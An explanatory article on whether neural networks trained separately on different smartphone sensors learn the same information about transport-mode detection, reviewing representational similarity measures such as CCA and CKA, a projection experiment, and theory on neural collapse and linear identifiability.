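# Do neural networks trained on different sensors learn the same information about a task?

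## The question and the concepts it needs

A phone on a train records several signals at once. Its accelerometer measures the shaking of the carriage and changes in speed, its gyroscope how fast the phone turns, and its magnetometer the magnetic field around it. A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. It can learn from any one of these signals to tell whether the phone's owner is walking, cycling, driving or riding a train. Engineers can train three networks for this task, each on data from one sensor alone. The question is whether the three networks learn to rely on the same information about the journey, and how anyone could tell.

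Researchers call each kind of input a modality, such as images, sound, text, or the readings of one type of sensor. Some modalities are more alike than others. Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021), in *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features*, tested the transport case experimentally and chose their sensors with this in mind. The accelerometer and the gyroscope both record the phone's motion. The magnetometer instead measures the surrounding magnetic field, which stays near the Earth's own 40 microteslas until something like an electric engine comes close, when it can reach 200.

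The answer matters in practice because a second sensor adds little if its network only recovers information the first network already has. It also helps explain where learned information comes from. If networks with no input in common learn the same information, that information probably reflects the task or the world rather than the peculiarities of one sensor.

### What a network computes, and how to look inside

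A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and outputs a new list. This new list is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and each number in it is a feature. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these lists into a table with one row per input and one column per feature. Most comparisons of networks start from two such tables.

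In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. The logit for the class "train" is a weighted sum of all the features, with weights specific to that class. A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A network may have a hundred features going into the last layer and only eight logits coming out, so the features can hold a lot of information that the logits don't.

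To find out what information a network's features hold, researchers freeze the network and train a separate predictor on those features. A predictor that uses only weighted sums of the features is called a linear probe. For example, one could train a probe on the magnetometer network's features to predict whether the train is standing at a station, even though the network was never given labels for this. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that the classes become easier for a probe to separate with each deeper layer.

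The restriction to weighted sums matters because a powerful enough predictor could dig the answer out of the raw signal, and its success would say nothing about the network. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build the restriction into the measure itself. Let V be the family of predictors allowed, Y the fact to predict and Z the representation. The usable information in Z about Y is

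I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

where H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average error (measured as cross-entropy) that any predictor in V reaches with Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it reaches without Z. A representation that encodes the label in a tangled way can contain all the information about it and still score near zero when V holds only linear predictors. Whether two networks contain "the same" readable information therefore depends on who is reading.

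A probe also shows only what information is available, not whether the network uses it. A layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's internal state when the model's output was a fabrication. A probe alone therefore can't answer the opening question, which asks what information the networks rely on.

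Comparing two tables of features requires corresponding rows. This is easy for two image networks because both can take the same images, as Klabunde and colleagues assume in their definitions. An accelerometer network cannot take magnetic readings, so researchers use paired samples, which are recordings of the same event by two sensors, matched one to one. Row 500 in both tables then comes from the same minute of the same trip. Without pairing, researchers could still compare accuracy, but they couldn't tell whether the networks fail on the same minutes or whether two minutes that are close together in one representation are also close in the other.

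### Shared and unique information

Shared information is information about the task that each input supplies on its own, and unique information is information about the task that only one of them supplies. In a simplified example, a phone's user is equally often standing still, riding a bicycle, riding an electric bicycle or riding a very smooth subway. Two yes-or-no answers, or two bits, identify the situation: whether the phone is shaking and whether an electric motor is nearby. The accelerometer and the magnetometer both detect the shaking, which makes it one bit of shared information. The magnetometer detects it because shaking tilts the phone back and forth in the Earth's magnetic field, which changes the readings along its axes. Only the magnetometer detects the motor's field, so whether a motor is nearby is one bit of information unique to the magnetometer.

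Information theorists write this as a sum. Let I(X; Y) stand for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. With R for shared (in the literature, "redundant") information and U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts, *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) gives these relations:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

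I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The last term, S, is synergy, the information available only when both inputs are known together. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, illustrate it with two random bits and a label that is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it, so S is one bit and the other terms are zero. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors, builds a similar test in which the class depends on the sign of the product of a heart signal and a brain signal. A network with only one sensor cannot learn synergistic information, so synergy hardly matters for comparing single-sensor networks, though it does matter for combining sensors.

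Three equations do not fix four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition. The one that Liang and colleagues adopt makes the shared information, R, depend only on how each input relates to the label, ignoring how the inputs relate to each other. In their second example, the label is 1 when two independent random bits are both 1. Each bit alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the label, and all of this counts as shared and none as unique (the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy). Yet a network that receives the first bit and a network that receives the second would have uncorrelated features and would assign different probabilities on half of all samples. So a high value of R does not guarantee that two networks will match sample by sample. In the phone example they can match, because one physical event, the shaking, reaches both sensors.

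R and U also describe the signals and labels independently of any network. A network may fail to learn information that its sensor supplies, or may learn only one of several cues that would each be enough for the task.

### Four things "the same information" can mean

Suppose someone trains one network on accelerometer data and another on magnetometer data, then reports that they learned the same information. That claim could mean any of the following.

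- Equal predictions: both networks name the same mode of transport for the same minute, mistakes included. Equal accuracy is a weaker finding, since two networks can each be right 80% of the time and err on different minutes.
- Equal decodable information: probes can read the same facts from both representations.
- Similar geometry: both representations arrange the samples alike, with the same minutes close together and the same minutes far apart.
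- Interchangeable parts: the early layers of one network can feed the late layers of the other through a small trained connecting layer, a procedure called stitching, and the combination still works.

Two networks can make the same predictions and still have very different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for a two-layer linear network with hidden layer h = W₁x and output W₂h. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output stays the same, but the hidden representation can be stretched and skewed. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arrange the samples' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. Q can change the geometry of the representation but not the information a linear probe can decode from it, because the probe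 can undo Q just as W₂ does. However, Braun and colleagues also show that if a network's outputs must be robust to random changes in its weights, its hidden representation has to reflect the task.

Predictions can also agree while the decodable information differs. One network may retain information about walking speed and the other about distance from the motor, without either affecting the prediction. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define sameness relative to a task. Two representations are equivalent for Y when neither adds anything about Y once the other is known. Equivalent representations give equal predictions if each network's last layer extracts everything its features hold about Y, which real last layers may not do. Equivalence on a fine-grained task carries over to any coarser version of it, but equivalence on the coarser task does not guarantee equivalence on the finer one. For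 example, two representations that are equivalent for distinguishing eight modes of transport are also equivalent for distinguishing motorized from unmotorized travel.

Geometric similarity gives firmer guarantees. If one representation is a rotated copy of another, every linear probe that works on the first works on the second after the same rotation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) extends this to imperfect copies. The mismatch that remains after the best rotation limits how much the best linear readouts of the two representations can differ, averaged over many possible things to read out. Because this limit applies to the average, a particular label can be an exception. The converse, that similar readouts imply similar geometry, holds only for representations that vary in few directions. Even two networks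 whose representations match perfectly can make different predictions, because they can apply different last layers to the same features.

Parts of two networks are also more likely to be interchangeable when their features have similar geometry. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses a measure of geometric agreement to derive a limit on the error of stitching between two modalities. Almudévar and Ortega found this pattern across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. When a simple map such as a rotation reproduced one layer's features almost perfectly from the other's, the stitched network nearly always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many poorly matched pairs also kept that much accuracy, so successful stitching does not imply similar geometry.

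All of those pairs received the same images, though, whereas two different sensors record partly different information. A network trained on accelerometer data won't represent the motor's field, however well it has learned, so even two networks that extract all the shared information should have representations that are only partly alike.

Stitching tests need to run in both directions for a related reason. In the four-situation example, the magnetometer network's features could feed the accelerometer network's last layer without loss, but the accelerometer network's features would leave the magnetometer network's last layer unable to tell a bicycle from an electric one. A successful stitch also doesn't show which cues the features carry. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained for other tasks on other modalities, and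 even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. A stitch needs features that keep the classes apart, and very different information can do that.

### Separate and joint training

The question concerns networks that learn separately, each from its own sensor and the common labels. A large body of work instead trains networks together so that they agree. Shaham and Lederman (2015), in *Common Variable Learning and Invariant Representation Learning using Siamese Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three toys on spinning tables. One camera sees a Yoda figure and a bulldog, a second camera sees the bulldog and a bunny, and each toy turns independently. Two networks, one per camera, train on pairs of snapshots. Training pushes their outputs together when the two snapshots were taken at the same moment and apart when they were not. To succeed, the networks must encode the bulldog's angle,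 which both cameras record, and ignore the other two toys.

Such networks are trained to agree, so finding agreement afterward shows that the sensors had something in common and that the training worked. It doesn't show whether either network would have picked out the bulldog on its own. The method can also discard useful information. Many current systems that combine modalities use a version of it called contrastive learning, and *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of the field, cites a proof that contrastive learning performs worse as more of the task-relevant information is unique to one modality.

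Two networks trained separately are not independent, even though neither is trained to match the other. They still have the same labels, and often the same architecture, and the labels alone push both toward features that separate the same classes. We should therefore expect some resemblance between any two networks that do the task well. It is harder to determine whether they resemble each other more than doing the same task would explain.

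Much of the earlier work on separately trained networks gave them the same kind of input. In *Convergent Learning*, for example, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and tried to match their neurons, first one to one and then in groups. An older experiment, in Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), came closer to the present question. They wanted to answer the philosophical objection that nobody could establish whether two networks with different internal dimensions represent anything in the same way. They wrote 627 measurements of light from color samples in four numerical codes and trained small networks on each code to name the color. They then computed the distances between each network's representations of the samples and correlated these distances across networks. For three of the codes, the correlations exceeded 0.8.

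Those three codes were all derived from a single instrument's readings, and they resembled one another before any training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The fourth code just numbered the samples in order and was almost uncorrelated with the rest. Networks trained on it were still fairly similar to the others, though less so, which suggests that learning the same categories accounted for part of the similarity. But the samples were sorted by color, so their numbers already contained much of the information needed to categorize them. A phone's accelerometer and magnetometer are a harder test because they respond to different physical quantities.

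## One architecture trained on three phone sensors

Moreau and colleagues trained the same network architecture separately on each of three phone sensors and then compared the features. The networks also had the same labels and recordings of the same minutes of travel, so only the sensor differed. This makes their experiment the most direct test of the question.

### The recordings and the networks

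The recordings come from the Sussex-Huawei Locomotion dataset, a public collection of phone-sensor data that three people recorded with several smartphones. Moreau and colleagues used the 2018 release, which covers one of these people and one phone, carried in the hand. It has 16,310 labeled segments, each 60 seconds long with 100 readings per second. The eight labels are still, walk, run, bike, car, bus, train and subway. Moreau and colleagues trained the networks on 13,000 segments and validated them on the remaining 3,310.

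Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021) describe the preparation of the same data in more detail in *Data Fusion for Deep Learning on Transport Mode Detection*. They gave each segment the label that applied at its 30th second, which loses little information because only 4% of segments contain more than one mode. They also sorted the segments by date before splitting them, so that neighboring minutes of one trip would not end up in both the training and validation sets.

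The comparison of networks used one signal per sensor. For the gyroscope, this was the rotation about the phone's y axis. For the accelerometer and the magnetometer, it was the norm, √(x² + y² + z²), which is the length of the three-axis reading and stays the same however the user turns the phone. The magnetometer's norm discards the information about shaking that the separate axes pick up and leaves mainly the strength of the surrounding field. This makes it harder to attribute any agreement between the accelerometer and magnetometer networks to both sensors picking up the same motion.

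The fusion study measured how well a network does with each axis and with the norm. These are its validation scores, in percent:

| Sensor | x axis | y axis | z axis | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 87 | 87 | 84 | 89 |
| Gyroscope | 81 | 81 | 79 | 77 |
| Magnetometer | 71 | 74 | 73 | 67 |

The scores are F1 scores. The F1 score for each mode of transport is the harmonic mean of the share of that mode's segments that the network identifies and the share of its answers for that mode that are right, so it is low if either share is low. A classifier that always names the most common mode gets 2.8%, so even the magnetometer's norm contains a good deal of information about how the phone's owner is traveling.

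Moreau and colleagues converted each segment of raw readings into a spectrogram, which shows how much power the signal has at each frequency over time. They computed it from overlapping five-second windows and shrank it to 48 by 48 pixels. They also stretched the low end of the frequency axis, because the band around 2 to 3 cycles per second best separates walking, running and cycling. In the fusion study, using spectrograms instead of raw readings raised the accelerometer network's score from 70% to 89% and the magnetometer network's from about 7% to 67%. Because this preparation emphasized the same rhythms in all three networks' inputs, it may account for some of the resemblance between the networks.

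Each network has three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 64 small pattern detectors, each applied at every position in the picture. These are followed by a layer of 128 features and a last layer that turns those features into eight logits. Each network received data only from its own sensor. Averaged over three random starting points, the F1 scores were 89% for the accelerometer, 80% for the gyroscope and 67% for the magnetometer.

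### Canonical correlation analysis

It would be pointless to compare the first feature of one network with the first feature of another, since the order of the features is arbitrary and two networks can spread the same information over their features in different ways. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gets around this by comparing weighted sums of features. It works as follows:

1. Run the same minutes through both networks to get two tables of features, X₁ and X₂, with one row per minute. Subtract the average from each column.
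2. Find weights a for the columns of X₁ and weights b for the columns of X₂ so that the two weighted sums, X₁a and X₂b, correlate as strongly as possible across all the minutes. These sums are the first pair of canonical variables.
3. Find a second pair in the same way, with the added requirement that its sums be uncorrelated with those of the first pair.
4. Continue until there are no features left. The correlations come out in descending order.

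Each set of weights picks out a direction in the space of features, and the weights CCA finds are the canonical directions. No trial and error is involved. As Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, explain, one first rescales each table so that all its directions have equal variance and none correlate with each other. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, then gives all the pairs at once:

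Σ₁₁^(−1/2) Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂^(−1/2) = U Λ Vᵀ

Here Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ contain the covariances within each table, and Σ₁₂ contains the covariances between them. The diagonal entries of Λ are the canonical correlations, and the columns of U and V give the weights once the rescaling is undone.

Because of the rescaling, multiplying one network's features by any invertible matrix doesn't change the correlations CCA gives, so Braun, Grant and Saxe's elephant would not affect it. But the rescaling also makes CCA ignore how much the features vary along each direction. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that two networks that match only in the directions where their features vary most get the same score as two that match only where they vary least. They also prove that any measure with CCA's invariance to invertible matrices gives the same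 score to every layer that has at least as many features as there are samples. The phone experiment is far from that limit, with 128 features and 13,000 segments.

To get a single similarity score, researchers usually average the canonical correlations. Two variants of CCA are designed to keep noise out of that average. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first drops the directions in which each network's features vary least, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the rest. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original features.

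They had evidence that a plain average mixes signal with noise. Many canonical directions kept changing long after a network's accuracy had settled. They compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through. The 100 best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 worst-matched soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions.

Neither SVCCA nor PWCCA fully solves the problem. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points and checked whether each layer was most similar to the same layer in the other copies. SVCCA and PWCCA identified the right layer only 10% to 15% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Their preferred measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and it identified the right layer 99% of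 the time.

Moreau and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty because they test whether the network's classifier depends on the directions that CCA ranks highest, rather than averaging. But they remove far less beforehand than Raghu and colleagues did, dropping only directions that together account for 0.01% of the variance. Most of the directions that might be noise therefore stay in and could in principle rank highest.

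### The projection test

Moreau and colleagues adapted a test from Raghu and colleagues, who trained two image networks from different random starting points. Raghu's group found the directions along which a layer of the first network correlated best with the same layer of the second, then erased everything else from that layer of the first network. The network was nearly as accurate as before with only 25 of the layer's 512 directions remaining.

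In the phone experiment, the test on the accelerometer network works like this. Moreau and colleagues use CCA with a second network to rewrite the accelerometer network's 128 features as 128 canonical variables. They keep the n most correlated ones and set the others to zero. Then they convert the result back into ordinary features, feed it into the accelerometer network's own last layer and measure the F1 score again. In matrix form, the features go through the projection

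P = B⁻¹ Iₙ B,

where B converts features into canonical variables and Iₙ keeps the first n of them. The second network serves only to choose the directions. None of its features enter the first network.

The last layer computes eight logits, each a weighted sum of the 128 features, so it can depend on at most eight directions. If the eight most correlated directions span the same space as these, the projection doesn't change the logits or the score, but if they span a different space, the score drops sharply. This test shows more than a linear probe does because it keeps the original last layer, so the score stays high only if the network uses the directions that remain.

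Moreau and colleagues also retrained the last layer on the projected features. Poor performance after retraining indicates that the projection removed the useful information, while a recovery indicates that the information was still there but the original classifier did not use it. The paper describes the retraining data inconsistently, as the validation set in one passage and as the training set in a figure caption and the general description of the method. If they used the validation set, the retrained scores would be too high.

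To check that the most correlated directions were special, they also ran the test with other choices:

- the directions least correlated with the second network,
- canonical directions picked at random,
- the directions along which the features vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA),
- random directions that have nothing to do with CCA,
- individual features, either picked at random or chosen because they were the most active.

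### Two networks with the same sensor

Moreau and colleagues first compared networks that had the same input and differed only in their random starting points. They did this with the phone sensors and with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, on which they trained ResNet-56, a well-known image network. They repeated each measurement five times.

The score was almost at its maximum with about as many directions as there are classes. This meant the ten most correlated directions for CIFAR-10, where the last layer receives 64 features, and the eight most correlated for the phone data.

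The least correlated directions gave the lowest scores. With the original last layer, keeping only the least correlated half of the directions left the score at its minimum. Retraining the last layer raised the score, but it stayed well below what random directions gave, so most of the class information was in the directions that CCA ranked as most correlated.

A random handful of canonical directions did worse than a handful of ordinary features, and its scores were unusually erratic. This rules out another explanation, that any few canonical directions would hold more information than ordinary features because canonical directions do not overlap. Moreau and colleagues attribute the random directions' results to luck. CCA separates the class information from everything else, so a random draw may or may not include one of the few directions that matter.

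PCA reached the maximum at the same number of directions, and it does not use a second network at all. This agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, who found that the nine directions of greatest variance in a CIFAR-10 network's features allowed a simple classifier to reach 94.1% accuracy, exactly as much as all 512. The other 503 directions gave only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. (Nine directions can be enough for ten classes because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

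The agreement between PCA and CCA is informative because CCA ignores variance. PCA finds the directions in which a network's features vary most, CCA finds the directions that best match a second network, and both find the directions the classifier uses. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar with their own measure. The last hidden layers of two CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each class.

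### Two networks with different sensors

Moreau and colleagues then repeated the test with a second network trained on a different sensor. For example, they kept only the directions in the accelerometer network that were most correlated with the magnetometer network's features. They left out PCA, the random directions and the individual features because these depend on only one network and would have given the same curves as before.

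The result was similar but weaker. With eight directions, the score was high but a few points below the full network's, and it peaked at roughly 10 to 20 directions. The paper shows these results as curves without exact values. The upper figure is also approximate because, on the phone data, Moreau and colleagues tested every number of directions up to 16 but only 32, 64 and 128 after that.

They conclude that the most correlated directions "overlap significantly" with the ones the classifier uses, which seems right. Eight directions are a sixteenth of the 128 available, and CCA picked them by their correlation with a network that had never received the same kind of input. If the two networks' class information had been unrelated, the top eight would not have been especially likely to include the directions the classifier needs, and the accelerometer network would probably have lost most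 of its accuracy.

The shortfall at eight directions could occur because the magnetometer network is bad at telling two modes of transport apart, such as walking and running. Its features would then correlate only weakly with the accelerometer network's distinction between them, and CCA might rank that distinction tenth or fifteenth instead of among the first eight. The accelerometer network would lose a few points at eight directions and regain them as more were added, which matches the curves. Scores for each mode could test this explanation, but the paper reports only overall scores.

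It is also unclear how much the kind of sensor matters. Moreau and colleagues draw one conclusion for all the pairs and do not discuss whether the two motion sensors matched each other better than either matched the magnetometer. They also do not report the canonical correlations. The projection test depends only on the ranking of the directions, so it would give the same result whether the leading correlations between the accelerometer and magnetometer networks were 0.9 or 0.5.

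The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one person's trips with one phone, and that person's habits could create correlations between the sensors that don't hold for other people. For instance, if this user tended to put the phone down on trains, stillness and a strong magnetic field would occur together more often than they do for most people. The test also covers only the last hidden layer and one measure of similarity. Moreau and colleagues expect PWCCA and CKA to give the same result, because both give more weight to high-variance directions, which are also the ones the classifier uses, but they did not test this.

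### Why CCA finds the logits

Moreau and colleagues explain their result with an idealized case in which two networks always produce identical logits. CCA finds the pairs of weighted sums, one from each network's last features, that correlate best. The logits are themselves such weighted sums, and they correlate perfectly between the two networks, so they or mixtures of them must come at the top of CCA's list.

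Real networks do not produce identical logits, but the argument still works if the logits correlate across the two networks more strongly than anything else in their features. Moreau and colleagues support this assumption with earlier work in which networks' predictions resembled each other more than their accuracy would suggest. Those networks received the same input, though, so for different sensors the evidence for the assumption comes from the projection test itself. The argument also requires features from the last hidden layer, because the logits are not weighted sums of the features in earlier layers and CCA could not recover them in this way.

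In one version of the abstract, Moreau and colleagues write that features from different sensors "still carry similar information". They found that the similar part consists mainly of the class scores, so the result is closest to equal predictions, the first of the four meanings of "the same information" set out earlier. The experiment doesn't show that the two representations have similar geometry, because CCA ignores distances. It also doesn't show that their parts are interchangeable, because the test never feeds one network's features into the other.

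### CCA fusion and the sum of the logits

The explanation has a practical consequence, which was the main reason for the study. Two groups had used CCA to combine sensors to recognize human gestures. Ahmad and Khan (2019), in *Human Action Recognition Using Deep Multilevel Multimodal (M2) Fusion*, trained one network on depth camera images and another on readings from body-worn motion sensors. They applied CCA to the two networks' features, added each pair of canonical variables and trained a new classifier on the sums. Imran and Raman (2020), in *Evaluating fusion of RGB-D and inertial sensors for multimodal human action recognition*, did much the same with video, gyroscope readings and body joint positions.

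If the leading canonical variables are just the logits in a different mixture, this procedure is a roundabout way of adding logits. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the two networks' logits and M for the matrix that mixes them. The sums are then

Y₁M + Y₂M = (Y₁ + Y₂)M,

and the new classifier can undo M. One could skip CCA and the extra classifier, add the two networks' logits class by class and pick the highest. The equivalence is exact only if M is the same for both networks, as it is when their logits are identical. The less the logits agree, the rougher it becomes.

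The published results fit this account. Imran and Raman classified 97.20% of 430 test recordings correctly by summing the probabilities from their three networks. With CCA they got 97.20% or 97.91%, depending on the classifier that followed. They concluded that combining features works better than combining scores, but the higher CCA result is only three more correct recordings. Ahmad and Khan reached 98.5% with CCA fusion of the depth images and motion signals, and 98.6% by combining the two networks' decisions. They reached 99% by adding edge-filtered versions of both inputs, but that changes the networks' inputs as well as how their outputs are combined.

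None of these comparisons tests the claim directly, because summing probabilities is not quite the same as summing logits. Moreau and colleagues infer the equivalence from the projection test and did not run the two fusion methods side by side on the phone data. Still, if CCA fusion had a real advantage over simple averaging, it would likely appear in the gesture results, which show almost none.

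### Similar features, different accuracy

Moreau and colleagues end by asking why the accelerometer network scores about 90% and the magnetometer network only 67% if their features are so similar.

The way the projection test works mostly explains this puzzle. The test keeps the directions in the accelerometer network that best match the magnetometer network, but the values along those directions still come from the accelerometer and are as precise as before. Even if the magnetometer network has a much noisier version of the same class scores, CCA can still use it to find the right directions.

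A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that some underlying signal s, with variance 1, indicates whether the phone is on a train. The accelerometer network's score for "train" is s plus a little noise with variance 0.1, and the magnetometer network's score is s plus independent noise with variance 1. The correlation between the two scores is

1 / √(1.1 × 2) ≈ 0.67.

If nothing else in the two sets of features correlates more strongly than 0.67, CCA ranks this pair first. The accelerometer network then loses nothing in the projection test, even though the magnetometer's score is half noise. The two networks estimate the same quantity with different accuracy. The paper doesn't report the canonical correlations, which would show how far apart the networks are.

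This also weakens Moreau and colleagues' suggestion that adding many sensors may be unnecessary because the networks would compute similar information. Two noisy estimates of the same quantity can be better than one if their errors are independent. The projection test can detect information that only one sensor has only by a drop in the score. In the fusion study, adding the magnetometer to the accelerometer raised the validation score slightly, by about three points.

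It is harder to tell what the networks have in common apart from the labels. Moreau and colleagues take their result to mean that the networks use information present in several sensors' signals, though they write that the nature of this information is "yet to be found". But logits can be correlated without a common cue. The accelerometer network might recognize a train by its vibration and the magnetometer network by its motor's magnetic field. Both networks' scores for "train" would still rise at the same times because they learned from the same labels, and CCA would match those scores.

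One way to separate these possibilities would be to pair each minute of accelerometer data with a different minute of magnetometer data from the same mode of transport, such as a minute on one train with a minute on another. If the canonical correlations stayed the same, the networks would share only information about the mode of transport. If the correlations fell, the networks would also share information about the particular minute, such as the train's speed or whether it had stopped at a station. Moreau and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results don't show which is true.

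## What theory predicts about shared content

The simplest explanation for the phone result is that the networks learned from the same labels. In an extreme case, the labels alone can make two networks' last hidden layers match perfectly on the training data, even if their sensors have nothing in common.

### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network gets every training sample right, because the network can still lower its error measure by becoming more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three families of image networks on seven standard datasets, training 480 networks in all. They found that the last hidden layer settles into a simple shape, a process they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

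- The features of all training samples in a class shrink toward one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common center, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. Two classes end up at opposite points, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1).
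- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The shape depends on the number of classes and not on the input. Suppose the accelerometer and magnetometer networks both collapse completely on the eight modes of transport. For any training minute labeled "train", each network then computes its own "train" point. Let M₁ and M₂ hold the two networks' class means, one column per class. Both are copies of one standard shape M*:

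M₁ = α₁U₁M*

M₂ = α₂U₂M*

Here α₁ and α₂ set the size of each copy, and U₁ and U₂ rotate the shape into each network's feature space without distorting it. It follows that

M₂ = (α₂/α₁) U₂U₁ᵀ M₁,

so a rotation and a change of scale turn one network's class means into the other's. CCA would find seven perfectly correlated pairs of directions, one fewer than the number of classes, and a measure of geometry such as CKA would also give a perfect score. The same would be true of a network that received only each minute's serial number and memorized the labels. A perfect match on training data is therefore no evidence that two sensors supply the same cues.

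Real networks only approach this extreme. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites recent proofs that collapse occurs in wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and that it is optimal for some deep architectures. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree. It begins before the network fits all its training data and increases gradually afterward. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard image network whose training features collapsed did not show the same collapse on test images.

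Even if collapse did carry over to new recordings, each network would place every new minute at one of its eight points, but sometimes at the wrong one. The networks' features would then match just as often as their answers did.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

A second result starts from what networks predict rather than how long they train. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any network that computes features f(x) from an input and compares them with a vector g(y) for each possible answer:

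p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. An ordinary classifier has this form, with g(y) as the last layer's weights for class y. So do many language models, where y is the next word.

Now take two such networks, the second with features f′ and vectors g′, and suppose they give the same probabilities for every input. The proof that their features match has three steps:

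1. Divide the probability of answer a by that of answer b. The sum in the denominator cancels.
2. Take logarithms, which leaves (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
3. Collect as many of these equations as there are features, using different pairs of answers. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, one can solve for f′(x) and get f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

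Roeder and colleagues trained a word-prediction model twice, with only two features so that they could plot the results. The plots looked different but nearly coincided after a linear map.

The third step needs at least one more class than there are features. A language model with tens of thousands of possible next words meets this condition. The phone networks have 128 features and only eight classes, so they would need 121 more. Eight classes give seven independent equations, which determine seven combinations of features (the differences between logits). The theorem allows the other 121 directions to differ completely. This fits the phone experiment, where the similarity was concentrated in about as many directions as there are classes.

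The theorem also assumes that both networks receive the same input. The algebra would still work for paired recordings, with f(x₁) for the accelerometer and f′(x₂) for the magnetometer, but the result would apply only if both networks assigned the same probabilities to every mode in every minute. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a match, and it would be rare because the two signals would have to be equally strong evidence each time. Networks that score 89% and 67% don't meet this condition.

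A linear map also doesn't guarantee similar geometry, since A can stretch and skew. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how training determines which of the possible maps arises in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. In an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps, the random starting weights affect the final geometry. Two runs almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and more data does not fix this. Weight decay fixes it because the best solutions then all have the same geometry. A difference in geometry between two sensors' networks could therefore come from the training procedure rather than the sensors.

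### Two classifiers that are right 90% of the time

Most networks are neither perfect nor identical, so a useful baseline is how similar two imperfect networks would be if they had only the labels in common. Suppose two classifiers use different sensors to decide whether a phone is on a train, yes and no are equally likely, and each classifier is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the label, meaning that for a given true answer, an error by one classifier doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong.

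Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of samples and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Since there are only two answers, they agree in both cases, for a total of 82%. The full pattern is:

| | Second classifier: yes | Second classifier: no |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier: yes | 41% | 9% |
| First classifier: no | 9% | 41% |

If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the correlation between the two classifiers' answers is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The classifiers could reach this correlation while relying on unrelated cues and failing for unrelated reasons, so it doesn't show that they found the same cue.

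The 0.64 is also the product of each classifier's correlation with the label, 0.8 × 0.8. This holds for any yes-or-no label when the errors are independent given the label, so the product is a baseline for real data. A correlation above it means the classifiers tend to fail on the same samples, and a correlation below it means each tends to be right where the other is wrong. Accuracy alone limits agreement to a fairly narrow range. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of samples, and independent errors put them near that minimum.

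### Re-pairing samples within each class

The product rule works for single yes-or-no answers. For whole tables of features, the re-pairing test that Moreau and colleagues did not run gives the same kind of baseline:

1. Compute the similarity of the two networks' features on the correctly paired samples.
2. Leave the first network's table alone and shuffle the rows of the second, but only among samples with the same label.
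3. Compute the similarity again, and repeat the shuffle many times to see how much the result varies.
4. Shuffle all the rows without regard to labels, to see what similarity remains by chance.

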